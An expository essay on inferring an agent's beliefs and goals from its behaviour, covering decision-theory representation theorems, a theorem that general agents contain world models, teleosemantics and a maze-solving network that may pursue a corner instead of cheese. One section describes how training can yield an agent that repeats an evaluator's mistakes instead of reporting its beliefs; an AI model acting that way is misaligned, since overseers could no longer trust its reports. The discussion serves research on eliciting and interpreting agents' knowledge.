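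From 5,000 time steps of observations and actions, the method estimated the forager's assumptions about the food, the penalties it placed on actions, and its changing beliefs about each box. The estimated beliefs correlated strongly with the true ones. The errors in the other estimates showed the trade-off between belief and desire. The estimated forager expected food to appear more often and disappear less often than the real one did, which would make it open the boxes more, but it also penalised pressing the button more heavily, which would make it open them less. As a result, it chose each action about as often as the real forager did.

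Wu and colleagues expected such errors to shrink with more data. That is plausible here because the method was given the structure of the task, everything the forager observed and the form of its planner, and had to estimate only a few numbers. There is no such guarantee for an animal in the wild or a trained network.

Economists have studied how much a researcher can infer from people's choices when their beliefs are unknown and may be wrong. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) considers people who choose how much attention to pay before deciding. In the simplest version of the model, choices identify one of two utility functions and the cost of attention, whatever the person's initial beliefs. They identify only certain features of the other utility function unless the researcher knows those beliefs. Once the researcher has both utility functions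 and the cost of attention, the choices also reveal the beliefs. A researcher can therefore sometimes separate beliefs from desires, but this takes a detailed model of how the person decides and usually some outside knowledge.

An observer may not need to separate an agent's goals from its beliefs completely. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions an agent might take in a new situation under any of the world models compatible with its behaviour. If all these models lead to the same action, the observer can predict it without knowing which one the agent has.

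## What competent behaviour shows about an agent's model of the world

If an observer knows how much an animal wants food, the animal's choices at a fork reveal where it expects the food to be. Decision theorists have shown that an observer can sometimes work out both the desire and the belief without knowing either in advance, but the observer has to know a very large number of the agent's preferences, and those preferences have to be consistent.

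### Probabilities and utilities from consistent preferences

A representation theorem shows that if an agent's preferences obey certain rules, there are numbers under which it always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains how choices yield such numbers. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can set the utility of Cardiff at 1 and Amsterdam at 0. If she is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4.

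In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive both probabilities and utilities from preferences, without assuming lotteries with known chances. In his theory, an act is any assignment of outcomes to states of the world. Going for a walk without an umbrella, for example, assigns a wet walk to rain and a comfortable one to dry weather. An agent that would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it stays dry treats rain as more probable. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences over all acts satisfy his axioms, some probability function and utility function together represent it as maximising expected utility.

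Real preferences can violate such axioms. Many people prefer a guaranteed $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires 0.34u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33u($2,500), and the second requires the opposite, so no assignment of utilities fits both.

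Savage's theorem also requires preferences over acts that nobody could perform, such as one that results in a wet walk even if it doesn't rain. A trained policy reveals far fewer preferences, because an observer sees only how it chooses among the actions it has.

Even a complete set of preferences yields unique probabilities only if each outcome has the same value in every state. Suppose an option gives a reward of x_L if the food is on the left and x_R if it is on the right. An animal that thinks the left is 75% likely values the option at 0.75x_L + 0.25x_R. Another animal thinks the two sides are equally likely but cares three times as much about rewards received when the food is on the left, so it values the option at 1.5x_L + 0.5x_R. This is always twice the first animal's value, so the two animals make the same choices. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), which examines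 whether the probabilities that language models report explain their decisions, accepts that nobody could observe such a difference and counts both cases as belief.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided impossible acts by having the agent rank propositions according to how welcome it would be to learn that each is true. In his theory, however, the probabilities are not unique. Let p(X) be the probability of a proposition and v(X) its value, with a value of 0 for anything already certain. For a suitable constant c, the following numbers rank every proposition in the same order:

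p′(X) = p(X)(1 + c·v(X))
v′(X) = v(X) / (1 + c·v(X))

Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to cheese being nearby, with a value of 1 if it is and −1 if it isn't. With c = 0.5, the probability becomes 0.75 and the values become 2/3 and −2. The agent in the second description is more confident that cheese is nearby and would mind its absence more, but has the same preferences. *The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory* (1997) treats this as a formal statement of how behaviour underdetermines beliefs and desires. A discussion of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* mentions that further conditions, such as unbounded utility, make the probabilities unique again. If values have no upper or lower limit, any c other than 0 would make some probabilities negative.

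A unique probability function derived from an agent's preferences may still not describe what the agent believes. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, argue that representation theorems cannot establish what degrees of belief are. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, agrees that such a theorem does not require the function to match the agent's degrees of belief, and the agent may have reached its preferences by some other rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* offers the reply that beliefs and desires may still be the best explanation of such preferences. That is plausible for people, but for a rat or a trained policy, one would first have to compare it with other explanations, such as habit.

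These theorems also do not show whether the attributed beliefs are true. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that we may be able to attribute a world model and a utility function even to a policy that acts purely at random. Their theorem starts from an agent's success in its environment instead of the consistency of its preferences.

### What success at many goals requires

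Richens and colleagues infer the environment from an agent's policy and known goals, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a known environment. They define a world model as any estimate, with limited error, of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to another given state.

They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. The agent observes the whole state, has at least two actions and never chooses at random. It also takes a goal as input, so an observer can give it different goals and compare what it does.

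A goal in this setting is a sequence of subgoals, each of which the agent must achieve now, at the next step or eventually. The number of subgoals is the goal's depth. A goal can also include alternatives, so a maintenance robot might succeed either by repairing a machine or by finding an engineer and raising the alarm.

The agent doesn't have to be optimal, but for every goal up to depth n it must satisfy

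P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × (the best possible P(success))

where δ is its maximum failure rate relative to an optimal agent. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy then determines an estimate p̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can achieve deeper goals. Even an agent that usually fails must carry accurate information about its environment if it meets the condition for deep enough goals.

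### Finding where the agent's choice switches

The proof gives a procedure for extracting the estimate. Suppose that one square of a maze is slippery, so that pressing "up" there moves the mouse up with probability p and otherwise fails. The observer doesn't know p, and gives the agent a goal with two alternatives:

- press "left" first, then press "up" in the slippery square ten times in all, moving up at most k times;
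- press "right" first, then do the same, moving up more than k times.

The agent can return to the square as often as it needs to, but it cannot influence how many of the ten presses work. Its first press therefore shows which alternative it is pursuing, and a competent agent will pursue the more likely one. If p is 0.7, the chances are as follows.

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Best first press |
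|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

The observer raises k one step at a time until the agent switches from "right" to "left". An optimal agent switches at 7, the median number of successes. Richens and colleagues subtract 0.5 from this number and divide by the ten attempts, which gives an estimate of 0.65. With 100 attempts, the agent switches at 70 and the estimate is 0.695. Each attempt counts as two subgoals and the first press as one, so ten attempts need a depth of 21 and 100 need a depth of 201. For an optimal agent, the theorem limits the error to 0.14 with ten attempts and 0.05 with 100.

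An agent with δ = 0.5 may pursue an option that is only half as likely to succeed as the other. In this example it could first press "left" at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could range from 0.55 to 0.75. The probabilities of rare events are also hard to recover from an agent's choices. If p were 0.01, the chance of no successes in ten attempts would be 90%, so an optimal agent would choose "at most 0" straight away, just as it would if success were impossible. Agents that handle only shallow goals can therefore do well without knowing about unlikely transitions.

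Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the procedure on agents in randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. The agents had learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration. The average error was 0.171 for the least experienced agents with goals of depth 10, and 0.031 for the most experienced with goals of depth 600. The procedure worked even though all the agents failed completely at some goals and so did not satisfy the theorem's condition.

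The agents in the experiment planned with an explicit world model that the researchers had built into them. The experiment therefore shows that an agent's choices can reveal a model that is already there, and only the proof covers agents without a built-in model. For the least experienced agents, raising the depth from 10 to 600 reduced the error only from 0.171 to 0.155. Most of the remaining error was probably in the agents' own models, so better extraction could not remove it.

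*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose at random. For random policies, δ must be below one half, because in the slippery square an agent that tossed a coin for its first press would achieve at least half the best possible chance of success for every k without knowing anything about p.

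### What the theorem says about belief

The theorem recovers the environment's real dynamics because it assumes that the agent actually succeeds. An agent with badly mistaken beliefs about the slippery square would choose the wrong alternative too often to meet this condition. Richens and colleagues explain that the same procedure recovers the agent's subjective model, accurate or not, if we assume instead that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to that model. This version yields beliefs, but it assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it. The original theorem doesn't assume this, and it shows only that the policy contains information about the world.

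Agents with very different mechanisms could contain that information. Richens and colleagues say they haven't shown that the agent uses a world model to plan, or established what it knows. A fairly short table listing the right first press for each k would pass the test for the slippery square. A table for every goal would be far larger, since Cifuentes notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. An agent that succeeds at a wide range of deep goals therefore very likely computes its choices from something more compact. That is a good reason to suspect an internal model, but the theorem doesn't establish that the agent has one.

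The theorem also improves on Conant and Ashby's 1970 result that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. According to Richens and colleagues, Conant and Ashby showed only that, under strong assumptions, a good regulator never acts at random. A device that does the same thing in every state meets that standard without being a model of the system.

The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents, whose goals concern only the next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. In the extreme case where all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal, whether the actions always work or never do. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an optimal short-sighted agent therefore place no limit on any single transition probability.

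The maze network's routes are many steps long, but the theorem doesn't apply to it either, because the network has no input for changing its goal. Its success in unfamiliar mazes may come from a world model, but this proof doesn't show that it must. Experimenters can change what a rat wants by making it hungry or thirsty, but they have no obvious way to give it a goal such as succeeding at most seven times out of ten.

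### Two internal models that fit the same behaviour

Observers usually see an agent pursue one goal in one kind of environment and want to know what it will do in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* examines how much they can infer. It represents the agent's view of the world as a structural causal model, in which a rule determines each variable's value from other variables and random background factors. An intervention, written do(z), replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value z.

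A belief, on this approach, is any statement of probability that follows from the agent's internal model M̂. For example,

P^M̂_d(Y = 1) = 0.8

means that the agent is 80% confident that decision d will lead to success. The model only has to match the agent's behaviour, and makes no claim about the mechanism that produces it. The agent chooses whatever maximises the expected value of Y, its utility, which lies between 0 and 1 and which the observer can also see.

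An agent is grounded in an environment if its model correctly predicts the effects of every decision there. It is reasonable to assume grounding for an agent with enough training in that environment. But several models can make the same correct predictions there and make different predictions about what happens after an intervention. The agent is weakly predictable after the intervention if at least one decision is a mistake under every such model, so that an observer can rule it out. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one.

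Theorem 1 states exactly when a decision d\* can be ruled out. If the agent observes nothing before it decides, the condition is that for some other decision d,

E_d[Y | z]P_d(z) − ( E_d\*[Y | z]P_d\*(z) + 1 − P_d\*(z) ) > 0

P_d(z) is how often the variable takes the value z under decision d, and E_d[Y | z] is the average utility in those cases. In all other cases, no one has seen what would happen if the variable had the value z. The formula therefore assumes that utility in those unobserved cases would always be 0 for d, the least favourable value, and always 1 for d\*, the most favourable. If d still has the higher expected utility, no grounded agent will choose d\*, but otherwise there is some internal model on which d\* is the better choice.

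The paper's main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for patients of five equally common types. The table shows who recovers in ordinary conditions, where a patient's blood pressure is either 0 or 1.

| Patient type | Blood pressure | Recovers with treatment 0 | Recovers with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | Yes | No |
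| 4 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | No | No |

Treatment 1 works for three types and treatment 0 for two, so the AI prefers treatment 1. Suppose all the patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at 1. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4. But the ordinary cases show nothing about how types 2, 3 and 5 would respond with a blood pressure of 1, and the AI's internal model could make different predictions about them.

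| Internal model | Recovery with treatment 0 | Recovery with treatment 1 | Preferred treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 80% | 1 |
| Second | 80% | 40% | 0 |

Both models match everything that anyone has observed. The formula gives the worst case for each treatment. For treatment 1 compared with treatment 0 it is

0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4

and for treatment 0 compared with treatment 1 it is

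0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8

Neither figure is above 0, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment. The behaviour carries some information, because both figures would be −1 without it. If blood pressure were already 1 in 90% of patients, and treatment 1 always worked for them while treatment 0 never did, the first figure would be 0.9 − (0 + 0.1), or 0.8, and a grounded AI would certainly choose treatment 1.

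Weaker assumptions make prediction harder. If the AI's model may differ slightly from the facts (by a total variation distance of 0.1), the worst cases fall to −0.55 and −0.88. The AI may also have learned to pursue a substitute for the patient's recovery. If the substitute is present in at least 90% of recoveries, the worst cases are −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the substitute relates to recovery, both worst cases return to −1.

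An agent's behaviour in a known environment cannot reveal some of its beliefs. For example, an AI might believe that a patient would have done just as well if they had belonged to another social group, or that they would have done better or worse. If patients in the first group have an average utility of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the AI could expect a change of group to alter that average by anything from −0.6 to 0.4. This range includes 0 whatever the average is, so an observer who has seen the AI only in this environment can never show that it thinks its decisions are unfair in this sense.

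### Many goals and changed mechanisms

The two results are compatible because they start from different evidence. Richens and colleagues assume success at many goals, whereas the medical AI has one goal in one environment. Adding more goals wouldn't show which internal model the medical AI has, because both models predict the same effects of each treatment on blood pressure and recovery. An AI with either model could therefore succeed at any goal that its treatments allow. Richens and colleagues likewise say of their own theorem that an agent can handle new goals without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other.

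Success after the environment's mechanisms change is better evidence here. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt for this case, which says that an agent able to adapt to enough such changes must have learned a causal model. When the agent's utility is known, the observer can again look for the point at which its choice switches. Suppose the medical AI has to pick one treatment for a whole population, and knows that a fraction α of the patients take the blood-pressure drug. Among the others, treatment 1 leads by 0.2. According to the second internal model, it trails by 0.4 among those who take the drug. The treatments are equally good when

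0.2(1 − α) − 0.4α = 0

so an AI with the second model would switch to treatment 0 once more than a third of the patients took the drug. An AI with the first model would never switch. This test works only if the AI really is trying to maximise recovery, and training may not have ensured that.

### Training that leaves the goal ambiguous

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study whether developers could train an agent to report its beliefs instead of inferring them from its behaviour. The difficult cases are facts that the developers cannot check. They define an honest answer as the one that the agent's own model makes most probable. A truthful answer is a correct one. They prove that under suitable conditions the two coincide for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information, so rewarding correct answers might seem to produce honest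 ones.

Training can reward two goals equally, as it does when the cheese is always in the corner. Friedl and colleagues call a training environment ambiguous between two utility functions, U and Ũ, if both have the same optimal policies in every training situation. If U and Ũ recommend very different behaviour outside those situations, and the training method may output any agent that is optimal in training, then it may output one that pursues the wrong goal.

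The proof uses an agent that is optimal for Ũ everywhere and has a correct model of the world. In training, its behaviour is also optimal for U, so the method provides no grounds for rejecting it. But in some new situation it does very badly by the standard of U. Because its world model is correct, an observer who recovered that model perfectly would still not know which goal the agent had.

For honesty, the two goals are giving the correct answer and giving the answer the evaluator will accept. Friedl and colleagues imagine an agent that labels code as correct or faulty and an engineer who checks the labels. If the engineer makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that is optimal for the training reward will repeat those mistakes instead of reporting what it believes. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make some on harder code, training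 may produce either an honest agent or one that predicts the engineer, because both would get the same feedback on their labels.

The second result shows what may happen, but not how likely it is. Real training methods are more likely to produce some agents than others that perform equally well, and some methods may be more likely to produce honest ones. The theorem does not cover methods that also use evidence from inside the network. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent's model has the same variables as the developers' model. If a network has no variable corresponding to cheese, it is unclear what an honest answer to a question about cheese would be.

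## What makes an internal state about one thing rather than another

Suppose a researcher finds a variable inside the maze network that changes with the position of the cheese. It also changes with the position of some yellow pixels and, in training, with the place where the mouse earned its reward. Philosophers disagree about what would make the variable represent the cheese rather than the pixels or the place of reward. Some say it depends on the actions the variable leads to, while others say it depends on the variable's causes or on the history that produced it.

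### Ramsey's chicken

Frank Ramsey's contribution to *Facts and Propositions* (Ramsey and Moore, 1927) describes a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. Ramsey suggested that we can say the chicken believes these caterpillars are poisonous, and mean only that it behaves this way. Avoiding them is useful if they are poisonous and wastes food if they are not. He proposed more generally that a set of actions that is useful if and only if p "might be called a belief that p", and that the belief is true if the actions are useful. He did not extend this to beliefs that people express in words.

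Later philosophers extended it into a view called success semantics. In J. T. Whyte's version, which Nanay (2012) examines in *Success semantics*, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the action it causes, together with any desire, will fulfil that desire. Suppose someone believes that the cookies are in the cupboard. If she wants to eat them, she will open the cupboard, and if she wants to keep them from the children, she will lock it. Both actions succeed if the cookies are there, so that is her belief's truth condition.

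In *Ascribing Thoughts to Nonlinguistic Creatures: Toward an Ontology*, Bermúdez (2003) applies a version of success semantics to creatures without language. The content of a belief is its utility condition, the state of affairs in which acting on the belief would satisfy the creature's desires. The content of a desire is its satisfaction condition. Bermúdez doubts that success semantics is right for people. Butterfill (2004) explains in *Review of Thinking without Words by Jose Luis Bermudez* that Bermúdez takes a theory that is too limited for human thought and asks whether it suits creatures whose thought is limited in the same way.

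An action usually depends on several beliefs, so one true belief does not guarantee success. Someone who is right that the cookies are in the cupboard will still fail to get them if she is wrong about where the cupboard is. Defenders of the theory reply that each belief contributes to many actions. If belief B₁ guarantees the success of one action when B₂ and B₃ are true, and of another when B₄ and B₅ are true, we can work out B₁'s content much as we solve simultaneous equations. A chicken may do enough different things for this to work, but the maze network performs only one task, so it provides few such equations.

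Even if all her beliefs are true, her action may fail because the cupboard is stuck. Whyte answered that anyone who acts also believes that nothing will get in the way. Nanay objects that people often act without any belief about obstacles, or when they think they have only a chance of success. One could instead define the extra belief as whatever would guarantee success when added to the others, but that would make the theory true by definition and therefore uninformative.

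Nanay therefore proposes a weaker theory. It covers only the representations that directly guide an action, such as those of an apple's position, size and weight when someone reaches for it. Getting these right makes the action more likely to succeed, whatever else the person believes, but doesn't guarantee it. Nanay argues that any animal that can chase prey or run from predators must have representations of this kind. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, argues that unnoticed obstacles are a problem for this version too. For example, if an apple would explode only when grasped properly, representing its position correctly would make the person less likely to eat it.

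*Success Semantics and Partial Belief* (Tang, 2014) discusses a different difficulty, that beliefs come in degrees. Someone who is 50% confident that p may well accept a free bet that pays $500 if p is false. Her action succeeds if p is false, although she half believes p.

### When many conditions fit the same success

A chicken that avoids certain caterpillars benefits if they are poisonous, if they contain a particular toxin, or if they belong to a species that makes chickens ill. If these conditions always occur together, the chicken's success does not show which one the chicken believes holds. Bermúdez acknowledges that existing versions of success semantics have a serious indeterminacy problem, and he begins to address it by working out how a creature divides its world into objects.

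A bigger problem for the maze network is that success semantics takes the desire as given. Suppose an activation pattern marks the branch that leads towards the top-right corner, and the mouse takes that branch. The pattern means "cheese this way" if the mouse wants cheese, and "corner this way" if it wants to reach the corner. Beliefs and desires trade off here again, so the theory needs a separate account of what determines the object of a desire.

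Some philosophers also doubt that content defined by success can explain success. If "the belief is true" means little more than "acting on it works", then saying that an action worked because the belief was true seems empty. *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* defends theories that define content by success, and argues that attributions of content can give good explanations of successful behaviour.

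### Why correlation is not enough

The toy theory, on which a state represents whatever causes it, leaves out desires but makes error impossible, as in the case of the white wall lit red. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, someone mistakes crumpled paper for a cat, and the theory implies that her state means "cat or crumpled paper". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

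A thought can be about something other than what caused it, even when nobody makes an error. Hearing about a friend's childhood dog may remind someone of his own childhood cat, so talk of a dog causes a thought about a cat. Perception also involves a chain of causes. When someone sees a chair, light from the chair forms a pattern on the retina, and both the light and the pattern correlate with the resulting internal state at least as well as the chair does. Yet the person tries to sit on the chair, so a theory of content has to explain why the state represents the chair and not the light or the retinal pattern.

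The maze network's states raise the same problem. If an activation responds to both the cheese and the corner, the causal theory implies that it means "cheese or corner". To call either response a mistake, we need a standard for what the activation is supposed to respond to.

### Functions and the frog

Teleosemantics bases the standard for correct representation on biological functions. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so pumping is its function. A diseased heart has the same function even if it can't perform it. Similarly, an internal state may have the function of occurring when some condition holds. If so, it misrepresents when it occurs without that condition. Most advocates of teleosemantics hold that such functions come from natural selection, learning or some similar process.

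The standard test case is a frog that snaps its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. The target is usually a fly, but it might be a pellet. Some state of the frog's visual system triggers the snap, and philosophers disagree about whether that state represents a fly, food, or just a small, dark, moving thing. If it represents a small, dark, moving thing, a frog that snaps at a pellet has made no error.

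Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot determine whether a frog's internal state represents flies or small, dark, moving things. If the small, dark, moving things around ancestral frogs were always flies, snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things were equally adaptive. The usual reply is that selection for a property requires the property to have made a causal difference. For example, hearts thump whenever they pump, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts.

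This reply doesn't settle the frog's case, because ancestral frogs got food by detecting small, dark, moving things. The visible features and the food both help explain why frogs have the mechanism. In a similar example from Karen Neander, a gene changed the shape of antelopes' haemoglobin, so they took up more oxygen, could live on higher ground, found richer pasture and had more young. Selection favoured the gene for all of these effects, so a theory of content has to specify which link in such a chain matters.

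Ruth Millikan argues that what a state represents depends on the system that uses it, which she calls its consumer. In the frog, this is the system for catching prey. Its snaps helped ancestral frogs only when there was food where they snapped, so the state means "frog food there". Papineau (2016) states this kind of view in general form in *Teleosemantics*. If a consumer whose purpose is to achieve E responds to a representation R with behaviour B, then R represents the condition C that ensures that B leads to E. This resembles success semantics, except that the consumer's biological purpose takes the place of a desire.

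On this view, R can represent C even if C is usually absent when R occurs. Vervet monkeys look up when they hear their alarm call for eagles. Papineau argues that the call would mean "eagle" even if clouds and aeroplanes prompted most of the calls, because looking up helps only if there is an eagle.

Critics object that Millikan ties content too closely to benefit. An infected fly does the frog no good, and neither does a healthy one if a crow is standing nearby, so the frog's state might have to mean "uninfected food with no crow around". Paul Pietroski made a related objection with imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation lets some kimu detect red, which they enjoy, so they climb a hill every morning to see something red. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's view, the kimu's state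 means "fewer snorf this way". But if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would eagerly go to it. Millikan accepts this result and replies that a state can represent a property other than the one that triggers it.

Neander looks instead at the system that produces the state. Selection can favour only responses that a system can make, and the frog's visual system cannot detect nutrients. The state therefore means "small, dark, moving thing there", and the kimu's state means "red". Error is still possible. For example, a frog with brain damage may try to catch an experimenter's hand. Neander also has a rule for deciding which cause in a chain a state represents. The visual system responds to light from the fly as a means of responding to the fly, not the other way round, so its state represents the object and not the light.

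Fred Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A state R indicates a condition C if P(C | R) = 1 under the conditions that normally hold, and R acquires the function of indicating C when learning connects R to a movement because it indicates C. Dretske worried that what a state represents is unclear when a creature has only one way to detect something. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down to mud with little oxygen, and a bar magnet can draw them upwards, where they die. It is unclear whether their magnets then misrepresent where the oxygen is or correctly represent the local magnetic field. In 1986 Dretske concluded that a creature represents something determinately only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it, because then no fixed list of nearer causes would be an equally good candidate for what is represented. He later dropped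 this as a requirement for having content at all.

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, starts from outcomes that a system achieves robustly, for example from many starting points. Such an outcome is one of the system's functions if it has been stabilised by natural selection, by learning from feedback or by contributing to the organism's survival. A state represents a condition if the correlation between the two most directly explains how the system achieves the outcome. A correspondence in structure can play the same role, as it does between the map in a rat's hippocampus and the rat's surroundings. Shea sets beliefs and desires aside as harder cases, so applying his theory to the maze network's activations wouldn't by itself show that the network believes anything.

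The table compares some of the answers for the frog, including one from Nicholas Agar that combines the visible features with the food.

| Account | What the frog's state represents | Is snapping at a pellet an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Food | Yes |
| Neander | A small, dark, moving thing | No |
| Agar | Small, dark, moving food | Yes |
| Dretske in 1986 | Nothing determinate, unless the frog can learn new ways to detect prey | Unsettled |

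*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists attempts by more than a dozen philosophers to solve this problem and concludes that important objections remain. Neander's answer helps explain how frogs see, because their eyes detect the visible features, and Millikan's helps explain why snapping keeps them alive. Dennett thinks that indeterminacy in a case like this is harmless, which is reasonable for the frog because we can describe everything it does without choosing between the answers.

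### Cheese, corner or reward

We can apply the same theories to the pattern that marks the branch towards the top-right corner. Suppose the pattern depends only on the walls, not on where the cheese is, and the mouse follows it past the cheese.

| Account | What the pattern would represent | Is it accurate when the mouse walks past the cheese? |
|---|---|---|
| Success semantics | The way to whatever the mouse wants | Depends on the desire |
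| Millikan | The way to the cheese | No |
| Neander | The way to the top-right corner | Yes |
| Dretske in 1986 | Nothing determinate | Unsettled |
| Shea | Probably the way to the cheese | No |

On Millikan's view, the pattern now misrepresents, because it helped to earn reward only when the branch it marked led to the cheese. On Neander's view, training could not have selected the pattern for responding to cheese, because it never did respond to cheese. The mouse that walks to an empty corner is like the kimu that walk to a red flag. The network does not meet Dretske's requirement, because it can learn no new ways to detect cheese once its parameters are fixed. On Shea's view, the pattern's correlation with the way to the cheese explains the network's success more directly than its correlation with the way to the corner, which helped only because the cheese was there.

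The activations that Mini and colleagues found to track the cheese are a little easier to interpret, because the cheese affects both the activations and the reward. But the theories might still differ on a yellow decoy that earned no reward. If the activations responded to the decoy, they would misrepresent it on Millikan's view but might correctly represent a yellow shape on Neander's.

These activations are less plausibly about reward itself. The network never received reward as an input, so on Neander's view nothing in the network could have the function of responding to it. On Millikan's view, reward is a later step in the causal chain, much as survival is for the frog. Reaching the cheese produced the reward, which led the algorithm to strengthen whatever had brought the mouse there.

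Training history also bears on the network's goal. In Papineau's theory, a desire is for the effect that led selection to favour it. The simulator gave the reward when the mouse reached the cheese, and reaching the corner mattered only because the cheese was in or near it. This suggests that the goal is the cheese, even though the cheese and the corner coincided. Similarly, the heart's function is to pump blood, although it also makes a sound.

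However, Papineau also holds that the specific function of a part is the most immediate effect it is supposed to have. A desire for water has fulfilled its function once the water is in the body, even if the stomach is not working properly. If one component of the network steers the mouse to the top right and another makes it approach nearby cheese, the first may have the function of getting the mouse to the top right. It would then be working properly even when the mouse walks past the cheese. Whether the network has such components depends on its internal organisation, which we can't determine from the record of its training.

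The historical answer may reveal little about behaviour. Suppose two engineers each train a network with the cheese always in the corner square, starting from the same random numbers. One engineer's program rewards reaching the cheese, and the other's rewards reaching the corner. Every image, move and reward is the same in both runs, so the two networks end up with identical parameters and will make the same moves in any maze. But if function depends on what earned the reward, one network has the function of reaching cheese and the other has the function of reaching the corner, because of a difference in code that had no effect on either network.

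If a network's goal is always what its training selected for, goal misgeneralisation is hard to describe. If a network trained to steer a mouse to cheese reliably steered it past the cheese and into a corner, we would have to call every run a failed attempt to reach the cheese. An engineer who wants to predict the mouse's route should therefore distinguish the function that training gave the network from the goal that best explains its behaviour.

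### How reinforcement learning might produce goals

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that learning can give a system goals as well as functions, but only if the learning is of the right kind. He contrasts reinforcement learning with supervised learning, in which each training input comes with its correct output. AlexNet, which learned to sort images into 1,000 categories through supervised learning, satisfies Dretske's conditions for agency. It learned to output "panda" when in a state that correlates with pictures of pandas, and it learned this partly because of that correlation. But it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

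In reinforcement learning, the feedback does not specify the correct action, and each action affects what the system observes next. The system has to learn to take steps that earn nothing at once but lead to reward later. Butlin illustrates this with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value Q(s,a) of each action a in each state s. After each step it adjusts the estimate in the direction of the error

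R + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

where R is the reward just received and Q(s′,a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the next state. Suppose that all the estimates start at 0, the cheese is worth 10, γ is 0.99, and the algorithm corrects the whole error each time. When the mouse first reaches the cheese, the estimate for its last step rises to 10. The next time the mouse takes the step before that one, it earns no reward, but the error is 0 + 0.99 × 10 − 0 = 9.9, so the estimate for that step rises too. Credit for the cheese gradually spreads back along the route. The maze network learned by a different algorithm, but that algorithm also favoured moves because of the rewards that came later.

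On Butlin's view, an agent is anything that has learned to produce outputs in response to inputs through a process sensitive to how those outputs contribute to later reward, which is their instrumental value. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best is generally not an agent, because its choices don't affect what situation it faces next. A program that plans a route on a map supplied by its programmer is not an agent either, because it has learned nothing. A trained network remains an agent after its parameters are fixed, because its past learning still explains its moves. The maze network therefore counts as an agent with a goal.

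This is a weaker sense of "goal" than the one psychologists test by devaluation. Butlin says he is not describing the difference between goal-directed and habitual behaviour, so the maze network could have a goal in his sense even if it acted purely from habit. His account also doesn't single out cheese or the corner as the goal, because it explains actions by their contribution to reward. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) suggests that systems that use a model of the environment to search ahead can do something we could reasonably call acting for reasons, but nobody built such a search into the maze network.

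### Representing what an action will bring

The frog's state is a response to something in front of the frog. Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021), in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, argue that reinforcement learning also involves representations that are not responses of this kind. A value estimate represents the total reward an agent can expect from a situation, and a forward model represents the states its actions might lead to. These representations can help the agent choose actions even if they don't describe the world accurately in other respects.

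Rusanen and colleagues stress that reward depends on the agent as well as on the stimulus. Sugar is rewarding to a capuchin monkey but not to a cat, and more rewarding to a hungry monkey than to a full one. They conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether a reward signal is really about glucose, grapefruit or flies.

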